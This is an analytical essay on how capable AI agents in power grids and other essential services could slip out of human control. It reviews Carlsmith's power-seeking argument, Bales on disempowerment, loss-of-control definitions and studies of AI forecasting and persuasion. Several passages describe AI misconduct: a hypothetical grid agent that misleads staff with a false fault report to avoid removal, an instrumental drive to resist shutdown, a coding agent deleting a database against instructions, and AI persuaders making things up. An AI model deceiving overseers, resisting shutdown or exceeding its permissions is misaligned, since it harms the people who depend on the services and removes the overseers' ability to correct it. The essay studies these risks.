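# Strategic AI in critical infrastructure and the danger of losing control

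## The argument in five claims, and the terms it uses

Strategic AI is artificial intelligence that can get results in the real world even when people or organisations oppose it. The term comes from a debate about the risks of relying on AI in power supply, transport, payments, health care and administration, as companies and public bodies increasingly do. Some people argue that this reliance is dangerous because anyone who lost control of a capable AI inside such a service would find it hard and expensive to regain it. Opponents reply that AI enters these services step by step, and that institutions catch mistakes along the way.

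### An electricity control room

In an invented example, the staff of an electricity control room keep supply equal to demand from minute to minute. They tell power stations to produce more or less, connect or disconnect lines, and in an emergency cut off some districts to save the rest of the grid.

Suppose the company buys an AI system that forecasts demand and recommends which power station to start. Staff read the recommendation and decide. If the supplier withdraws the system, the work becomes slower and somewhat worse, but little else changes.

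A year later the company lets the system act as an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The agent sends the switching orders itself, within limits, while staff watch and can override it. Then the experienced operators retire, and the company does not replace them. It also gets rid of the training simulator. The manual procedures are out of date because engineers have changed the equipment. The agent's permissions have not changed, but nobody in the building can run the grid without it.

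In this story, the AI's authority and the service's dependence on it increased at different moments. Authority is what an AI system may do, and has the technical means to do, without a person's approval. It jumped when the adviser became an agent. Dependence is the degree to which a service fails or worsens when its AI is unavailable. It jumped when the operators left. The two often rise together, but a company can depend heavily on a forecasting tool that has no power to switch anything if its staff have forgotten how to forecast.

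*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what the staff gave up. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, the freedom to change the goals, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the main one. In the control room, the adviser took over some of the deciding and the agent took over the intervening. By the end, even the sensing may run through the AI. The company can still set the goal of keeping the lights on, but it cannot achieve it without the AI.

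Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superhuman level is enough for this to happen. This seems right about dependence. But their notion of control is very broad, as they accept when they write that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. A more specific argument is needed to explain why AI would be worse than any other machine people have come to need.

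### Strategic capacity

The usual candidate is strategic capacity. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* divides it into three parts:

- predicting the world, and above all predicting individual people and groups;
- social skill, which covers persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan when circumstances change.

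According to the essay, the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills. The skills are quite different from technical skill, so a program that balances a grid perfectly may have no strategic capacity. An agent in the control room would show some strategic capacity if it foresaw that the shift manager would cancel a shutdown test during a cold spell, persuaded her to cancel the next one too, and over several years acquired its own budget and contractors. It would not need to be good at everything, since it could pay or persuade people to do what it could not.

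The essay calls these skills "situated" because a system's level of skill depends on where it is and what it can use. A reader objected in the comments that he could build a small agent on his laptop, with no safe goals or enforced limits, and humanity would lose nothing. The author agreed, replying that such an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable groups of people. An agent sealed inside a simulation, unable to affect the outside world, has no strategic power.

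The reply saves the idea, but it also means that nobody can judge a model's strategic capacity from the model alone. The same model has little of it on an isolated laptop and more with a bank account, an internet connection and a manager who follows its advice. So a company that installs a model in a control room may increase the model's strategic capacity without changing its code. Strategic capacity also depends on the opposition, because people with good AI tools of their own are harder to outmanoeuvre. The essay acknowledges that this might in principle keep humans ahead, though it was not the author's main hope.

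### Services that cannot simply stop

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as power, water, transport, communications, payments and hospitals. Social infrastructure is a wider term that also includes the institutions that run a society, such as courts, welfare offices and government departments. Failures in these institutions can be much harder to see. When the grid goes down, everyone in the area knows at once, but a welfare office could wrongly refuse claims for years before anyone notices the pattern, because each claimant sees only their own refusal.

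The harm from withdrawing an AI depends heavily on whether the service has a safe state, a condition in which staff can halt it without immediate serious harm. Aviation's safe state is having the aircraft on the ground. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) models AI "circuit-breakers", automatic interventions that stop a runaway process and allow a quick restart, on stock-market trading halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. A whole electricity grid has no comparable safe state. One reactor can stop because other power stations carry the load, but Gruetzemacher warns that the loss of power infrastructure could affect people's life-support equipment.

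A service without a safe state needs a fallback, which is the staff, equipment and procedures that keep it running without its AI. How quickly the fallback can take over matters as much as whether it exists. An airline can leave its planes parked while it calls people in, but a control room needs trained operators within minutes, so a list of retired staff who might come back next week is nearly worthless.

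### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do a wide variety of tasks) come to operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a case where recovery was possible but ruinous would count as loss of control. The new wording includes such cases. This matters for essential services, where people could probably always shut the AI down eventually, but the shutdown's consequences are the problem.

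The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold for loss of control, referring to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, states in its *Q&A* (2026) that control is lost when a model departs from its authorised limits and the human operator can no longer prevent or contain the bad results. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

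For a particular service, a practical definition of losing control is that the responsible people cannot direct, limit or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. An override that takes an hour might be adequate in a court registry but useless in a control room. Under this definition, a company could lose control for a single afternoon, which Bengio and colleagues would not count unless regaining control was extremely costly.

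They also confine their discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. Passive loss of control happens when people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, covers both kinds. So does Gruetzemacher, whose "accidental" category includes a society that has lost the skills to manage without AI, or cannot collectively decide to switch it off. The extreme form of passive loss of control is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power.

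*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss-of-control events into three degrees. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare. They ranked these by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using estimated economic cost as a proxy for both.

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
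|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, containable at perhaps great cost | In a written scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent damage | Human extinction |

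Eight of the 12 scenarios fall under bounded loss of control and four under strict loss of control. None falls under deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not regard as true loss of control. They cap deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

That boundary is more useful to a national security adviser than to a hospital director, because a failure that killed a dozen patients in one hospital and ended the same day would probably rank as a deviation. The two scales are also less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for each scenario's severity and its persistence. A short catastrophe and a mild harm that never ends could end up at the same point. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. The three degrees are still useful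 for describing an event's size, as long as nobody takes "deviation" to mean harmless.

Most things that go wrong with AI are ordinary malfunctions. For example, a power company's forecasting tool misjudges the evening peak, an operator notices, and the company starts another power station. A fault stays ordinary if people can still step in, whatever its cause. Stix and colleagues argue that even a "pure malfunction", with no conflict between the system's goals and anyone's intentions, could set off loss of control if the system had enough access and permissions.

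Misuse is different again, because a person is directing the AI. If a criminal uses an AI to break into the control room, the company has lost control of its grid, but the criminal still controls the AI. But Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control, in which case the misuse is also a loss of control.

### The five claims

With these terms the argument fits into five claims.

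1. Some AI systems have strategic capacity, or will have it.
2. Some of these systems will act outside their authority.
3. They will hold authority in services that people need.
4. Dependence will make withdrawing them slow or costly.
5. Gradual deployment and institutional checks will not correct this in time.

Gradual deployment means introducing AI in steps, with time between them to observe and correct. An institutional check is any law, regulator, audit, court, market pressure or human approval that can limit or reverse the use of AI. Opponents mostly dispute claim 5, though many also doubt claims 1 and 2.

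The first three claims resemble the conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for active loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity to do so. They judge the environment by how critical the service is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues use similar categories in their method for examining deployments. Claims 4 and 5 are specific to essential services.

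The full conclusion is that a strategically capable AI will overstep its authority inside an essential service and that people will be unable to remove it without terrible harm. This conclusion needs all five claims, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If dependence stays low, for instance, the operators can switch the agent off and run the service by hand. But the claims also make one another more likely. An AI with enough social skill might talk its way into authority that nobody meant to give it, or persuade managers that the fallback is a waste of money. Philosophers have long disputed whether strategic skill leads to power over people, and claim 1 alone doesn't settle the question.

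A damaging failure requires much less. If forty control rooms used the same model and an update left it unable to recognise a rare kind of ice storm, all forty agents would issue the same wrong orders on the night of the storm. Every order would be within the agents' authority, and there would be too few operators left to take over. This is a correlated failure, in which many sites fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a defect. It requires authority, dependence and a correction that comes too late, but not claim 1 or claim 2. Even authority is unnecessary if the model only gives advice and nobody is left who can tell that the advice is bad.

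One way to separate the two sources of danger is to imagine replacing the AI with ordinary software that has the same permissions and the same defect. The harm that would remain comes from dependence, and the rest comes from the AI's strategic capacity, mainly its ability to resist correction by hiding the defect from people looking for it or arguing against its removal. Gruetzemacher proposes a different remedy for each source. A circuit-breaker stops an accidental runaway by cutting the connections that drive it. An adversary adapts to each countermeasure, so for that case he proposes a planned series of increasingly drastic steps that ends, in the worst case, with people shutting down the power supply themselves.

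## Does strategic skill lead to power over people?

Strategic skill doesn't by itself give an AI power over people. A brilliant strategist may have modest aims or strong opponents, or may get everything they need by honest trade. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain why an AI would seek power, why people would lose when the AI gained, and why people couldn't win the contest.

### Why a planning system would seek power

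Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), sets out the case one premise at a time. It focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

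A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, has no strategic awareness because it models only the game. A chatbot that wrote an excellent essay on military coups wouldn't qualify either, unless it used that knowledge to choose its own actions.

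Strategic awareness is less than strategic capacity, since a system can understand what power would do for it and still be unable to get any. But awareness lets a planner notice that it has a reason to seek power. Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, so almost any objective gives an agent some reason to acquire it. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Suppose the objective of the agent in the electricity control room is to keep blackouts as short as possible. More computers would improve its forecasts, and having its own contractors would speed up repairs. It can't shorten blackouts while it's switched off, so it also has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

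In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, and later to grab the seekers' ramp and lock it inside before the search began. Carlsmith cautions that the world was very simple, that it isn't clear how much the players planned, and that the experimenters apparently wanted to see whether tool use would emerge, so they did nothing to discourage it.

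He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. A system might plan toward badly chosen goals and still never consider seizing power, perhaps because its training punished such plans. He thinks this would be hard to achieve in a system that fully understands how useful power would be, but he doesn't rule it out.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reports several further objections. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the supposedly universal subgoals separately and found the case good for some and poor for others. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that the goals of real systems won't be a random sample of all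 possible goals, because people's intentions and training methods constrain them. Goertzel's objection seems to me the most serious. It doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which is still a reason to examine how a particular system behaves, but it means that the idea can't replace that examination.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's full argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplied the estimates. In the table, "such systems" means systems with all three properties, and the last column gives the product of the estimates up to and including that row.

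| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
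| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is "about 5%", the figure the report is known for. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises exactly. He treats all these numbers as rough. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the six premises, so a reader can't tell which ones he had revised.

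For essential services, the fourth row may matter more than the last. Carlsmith's original figures imply a more than one in eight chance that AI systems seeking power will cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Humanity could recover from damage on that scale and still suffer badly for a decade.

Carlsmith's list of things a power-seeking system might do includes making people more reliant on it and taking control of physical infrastructure, though none of the six premises mentions dependence. In the control room, the company rather than the AI created the dependence, by saving money on staff.

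### The dispute over multiplying

Many people distrust this kind of arithmetic, and Carlsmith lists the main complaints himself. One is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If two claims each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% if they are unrelated, but 50% if they always come true together. Carlsmith's method accounts for this in principle, because he asks for the probability of each premise given the ones before it, but the person estimating may still misjudge those probabilities.

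Another complaint is that the answer depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. Six premises at 80% each give 26%. If an author splits each premise in two and still assigns 80% to each, the answer falls to 7%, although the actual risk is the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called this pattern the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The last complaint is that a conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. Carlsmith agrees, and therefore regards his figure as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

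He replies that using fewer premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things must happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions and admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

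*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: the science stalls, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success, supposing the previous ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of disaster. At 90% each the chance is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is 66%. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each way of surviving therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of disaster.

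This framing is useful because it makes optimists say exactly what they are relying on. But the risk estimate is still a product of several numbers, so anyone who thinks of a fifth way to survive can lower it again. The results also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues against multiplying the same risk factors for every route to disaster, because different routes need different factors. Criminals, for example, can do great harm with an AI that has hardly any autonomy. The correlated failure of forty control rooms is another route. Multiplying Carlsmith's six numbers estimates the risk from only one route. I would use the numbers to find out where two people disagree, and put little weight on their product.

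### From AI gaining power to people losing it

Carlsmith's fifth premise is the step from AI systems seeking power to humanity losing it. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales examines this step in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He doubts that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, but he assumes it for the sake of argument and asks whether people would then have less power.

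The answer depends on what "power" means. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, while power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales uses "domination" for power over others held without a legitimate claim to it, and domination always has a victim. A good basketball coach doesn't dominate the players, because they consent to the coach's power and benefit from it. Gaining power-to doesn't require a victim. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more than before, and so can the patients.

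The reasons for expecting AI to seek power are reasons to expect it to seek power-to, the ability to achieve its goals. Only power-over, control of others, guarantees that someone else loses power. So even if AI gains power, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. The argument that they will uses "power" in the first sense when it claims that AI will gain power, and in the second when it claims that one side's gain is another's loss. This shift is easy to miss. If the control-room agent obtains more computers and uses them to predict storms, its power-to grows and the residents have fewer blackouts.

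Bales then asks what people could actually lose, and distinguishes three things:

- domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food, shelter or company;
- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

People could suffer one of these without the others. In Bales's most extreme example, humans keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy, so people live well but have no say in most of what happens. Gradual disempowerment could lead to a similar situation on Earth.

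He finds two better arguments for expecting such losses. The first is that an AI with plenty of power-to may still want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering by shutting it down or building a rival. The second is that an AI may, without coercing anyone, take resources that people need or make the world harder to live in because this serves its own purposes.

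Both arguments become much stronger if the AI has what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A share-trading system that aims only to advise on one trade in the next minute would gain nothing from world domination, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a reason to resist even small interruptions. Infrastructure companies could easily slip from narrow goals to broad ones. "Match supply to demand for the next five minutes" is narrow, while "keep blackouts in this country to a minimum" is broad, and is an ordinary goal for a power company to state in its annual report. Bales also notes that many systems with narrow goals might together do what one ambitious system would. He sets that possibility aside, although an economy full of specialised agents might work that way.

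Another weakness of the first argument is that it applies only to AI within a limited range of capability. An AI that is too weak can't gain power over people, and one far stronger than they are has no reason to control them, because it gains little from their labour and has little to fear from them. An AI has both the ability and the reason only between these extremes, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. AI that improves steadily might be bound to pass through this zone, or the zone might not exist, because any system able to overpower people would already have no need of them. The second argument doesn't depend on the zone, since an AI can take what people need whether or not it finds them useful or threatening.

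Even inside the zone, force may be a bad strategy. Countries often get more from each other by trade than by war, because war is expensive and the attacker may lose. An AI that used force would risk people retaliating with the AI systems they still controlled, or allying with the AI's rivals. It might do better to pay people for their work and give them a reason to keep the peace.

I find this persuasive for an AI that has to bargain with people who can refuse a deal. But a town that can't run its grid without the AI has little power to negotiate good terms. Bales acknowledges that AI systems might use economic pressure to gain power over people without using force, but says that this would need a separate argument. Dependence on the AI seems to be a large part of that argument.

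Early in his argument, Bales gives three reasons why AI systems might succeed in seizing more power: they would be more capable than people in many fields, they would be more numerous, and people would already have placed them inside military and economic systems. This handover appears again in his closing list of claims that need support. It also bears on whether AI would dominate people. On one view, a person is dominated by anyone who can control them at will, even if the controller never does so. Bales thinks it relatively clear that AI would dominate people in this sense if capable and numerous AI systems received control of crucial military and economic systems and used it to gain wealth, technology and political power. He considers it uncertain whether they would exercise their control over people.

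Handing control to a system without strategic capacity would be less serious in this respect. Ordinary software that can cut off a district can't use that ability to threaten the people who live there, whereas an agent that understood the value of such a threat could.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts extreme assumptions about AI's capabilities and goals, and notably weaker otherwise. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He leans towards scepticism but regards the matter as unsettled.

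### Three-dimensional chess

Bales grants that AI would be good at getting power. Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, questioned this in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. The chess phrase refers to long, elaborate strategies that no human could follow. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that pursues goals over years. But they argue that such an AI wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage.

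Barak and Edelman think a long-term AI would compete against humans who have short-term AI, not against the unaided humans that most discussions assume. Short-term AI produces things people can judge on their own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or this week's share trades. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. People would lose control only if the second firm were far better, which they doubt.

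Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models are much more accurate than simple averages a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks with longer forecasts and eventually disappears. They expect the same of economies and politics, where huge numbers of people react to one another. A chess computer can sacrifice its queen because it has searched the possible replies and found that the sacrifice works. A company has no such list of replies to search. Extra intelligence helps very little beyond a certain horizon, and strategy mostly concerns what happens after that point.

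A second reason is that training an AI by trial and error gives it little information if success comes only at the end of a long chain of actions, any of which could ruin the attempt. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts avoid one, but only about 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to keep training AI on short tasks, and they saw no reason why long-term goals should reliably emerge from that. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. After ten repetitions of "blah", the eleventh is very easy to predict, so a system trying to maximise its success over a whole page would fill the page with "blah", but GPT-3 didn't. They concede that long-term goals might still arise by accident. This part of the essay depends on the training methods of its time and is more dated than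 the point about prediction.

The essay also offers evidence from human leaders. If the ability to process information were the key to running companies and countries, their leaders should be exceptionally good at processing information. The essay reproduces Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance tests, grouped by occupation, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
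|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman say that if cognitive ability were decisive, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of this ability.

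The figures show that Sweden doesn't pick its leaders mainly by test score. They show less about whether a higher score would make someone a better leader, because they don't measure how well the leaders did their jobs. Barak and Edelman answer that companies paying so much would surely hire cleverer people if it helped. That may be true, but among the chief executives the average score rises with the size of the company, which suggests that ability matters to some extent. We also can't learn from a sample of human beings what happens far outside the human range.

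An army entrance test also leaves out much of strategic capacity, especially social skill. Barak and Edelman think AI's particular advantage would lie in processing information, and they are sceptical about superhuman manipulation. They point out that being smarter than a dog is little help in talking it out of a bone. But a control room manager, unlike a dog, reads briefings and could be persuaded by them.

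### Actual opponents and borrowed authority

One reply is that an agent only has to foresee the future better than the people in its way. A reader made a related point in a comment on the essay, arguing that an AI would need only one long-range plan that gave it a significant advantage, so the essay would have to show that no such plan exists. But Carlsmith thinks that future opponents will probably be much better equipped than those of 2021, with AI tools of their own, so the comparison can favour either side. The control-room agent might face only a tired shift manager and an overworked safety inspector, or it might face a national security agency with excellent AI.

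Barak and Edelman's own favourite comparison, chess, casts doubt on the view that a person with good AI tools can always compete. A footnote to their essay records that teams of humans and computers consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the human partner would contribute nothing. Human judgement may stay useful for longer in the real world, which is less predictable than chess.

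Power is also useful when the future is unpredictable. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and options are most valuable to someone who can't tell what is coming. A company that is unsure about next year keeps cash in the bank. An agent could similarly build up money, spare computers and friendly managers, and decide later how to use them. It could do this without an elaborate plan if it habitually took chances to gain resources and kept what it gained.

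The other reply is that people may give an agent much of the power it would otherwise need strategic skill to win. An agent assigned to switch power lines, for example, already controls them without having to outwit anyone. Bales and colleagues list this as a separate way for AI to acquire power, alongside superior ability and large numbers, and give the example of armies that let AI control their drones. Cappelen and colleagues think that AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous if millions of copies controlled weapons and large parts of the economy. Carlsmith notes that automated infrastructure would be easier for an AI to take over than infrastructure that needs human workers.

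Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would ever trust an AI chief executive blindly. They expect boards to prefer an AI adviser that explains how each decision improves something people can measure. This safeguard works only while somebody can tell whether the explanations are any good. Once the experienced operators have retired, the board approves the adviser's recommendations without examining them, and the AI effectively becomes chief executive even though the board never decided to trust it blindly.

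However, replying that people would give the AI authority weakens the case that strategic skill makes it dangerous. If an AI of ordinary ability could do great harm because people had given it control of the grid and dismissed everyone else who could run it, then much of the danger comes from that handover rather than from strategic skill.

### Taking the strategy away

Carlsmith gives an example that helps separate the two. An AI runs a grid that supplies towns A and B, but its objectives are flawed, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. Carlsmith considers this much less dangerous than a system that also hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists people who try to remove it from the grid. He argues that harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to limit because the system won't resist correction. But he is judging the danger to humanity's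 whole future. In the short term, either system would be equally bad for a patient in town B whose ventilator has stopped.

We can again test this by replacing the AI with ordinary software that staff depend on just as much but that has no strategic capacity, and asking what danger remains. Suppose the software has the same flaw, and staff need one hour to notice that town B is dark and five more to bring in people who can switch the lines by hand. The blackout then lasts six hours. The flaw, the software's authority to switch lines and the slow fallback cause that harm without any strategic skill.

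The strategic agent, by contrast, predicts which records the staff will check and blames a fallen line, so they send a repair crew to the wrong place and leave the agent running. The same thing happens in the next two storms. The extra blackouts are the harm added by the agent's strategic capacity. That harm could be much larger if the agent used the time to gain access to other grids, or zero if the staff recognized the false explanation at once.

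Dependence is sometimes difficult to hold fixed because the agent may have helped create it. If the agent persuaded the manager two years ago that the manual control desk was a waste of money, part of the five-hour delay is due to the agent's strategic skill, which would not be true if the company had closed the desk to meet a savings target. Anyone applying the test to a real service therefore needs to know why the fallback is slow as well as how slow it is.

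## How to measure an AI system's strategic capacity

The better the control-room agent is at predicting the staff, persuading them and planning around them, the more harm it could add by misleading them. Researchers have tested AI systems on versions of all three skills, usually one at a time and often for reasons unrelated to loss of control. Some of the results are strong, but they cover less of strategic capacity than the headlines suggest.

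### Predicting people and events

A good test of prediction uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, because an AI system can't have read the answers during training. The system answers in probabilities, so that a forecaster who said 95% and was wrong loses more points than one who said 60%. The test also compares the system with superforecasters, the small group of people whose forecasts are consistently the most accurate.

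In February 2026, people still forecast better than AI systems. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a running comparison of AI systems with its professional forecasters and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute put AI systems level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

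The best of these systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, then change the instructions and run it again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a human forecaster. Speed is another advantage. One system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer a single question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week.

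That author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but describes the tournament wins as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Parity on ForecastBench means only that the difference between AI and skilled people was too small to detect. The money that AI forecasters have made is harder to interpret. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Cup, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio of bets, which could easily be luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the betting market Kalshi. A result picked from the top of a ranking also owes something to luck, but it shows how forecasting skill could turn into resources.

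Barak and Edelman argued that intelligence stops helping beyond a certain time horizon. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So skill can extend the horizon, at least fivefold in this case, without removing it. An AI that only matches superforecasters may still predict events much further ahead than a shift manager can.

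Tournaments leave out the kind of prediction that a strategist needs most. The control-room agent needs to know how the chance that the manager will cancel a shutdown test would change depending on which weather forecast it showed her. Knowing only the chance itself is of little use to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these conditional and causal questions. About a year before that article appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions and expected gradual improvement.

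Tournament questions also tend to concern public events, such as elections and new laws, about which there is plenty of evidence to read. There is much less to read about a shift manager, but an agent that has handled her messages for three years may know her habits better than her colleagues do. To test an agent for a particular service, evaluators would therefore have it predict what named members of staff will do, with their consent, and compare its predictions with those of people who work beside them.

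### Persuading people

A persuasion test should measure what the audience believes or does afterwards, because a judge's opinion of a message may not predict its effect. The human competitors should be skilled and motivated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that met both conditions. They ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later.

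In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the effect for each group, in points on that scale, relative to a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
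|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the debaters many advantages. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised for two four-hour sessions against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to someone from one of the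 human groups.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

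This suggests that the company could take an inexpensive precaution in the control room by limiting how much and how fast the agent writes to its supervisors. But even the slowed-down AI argued as well as coached debating champions, and safety inspectors rarely have to resist such skilled persuasion every day.

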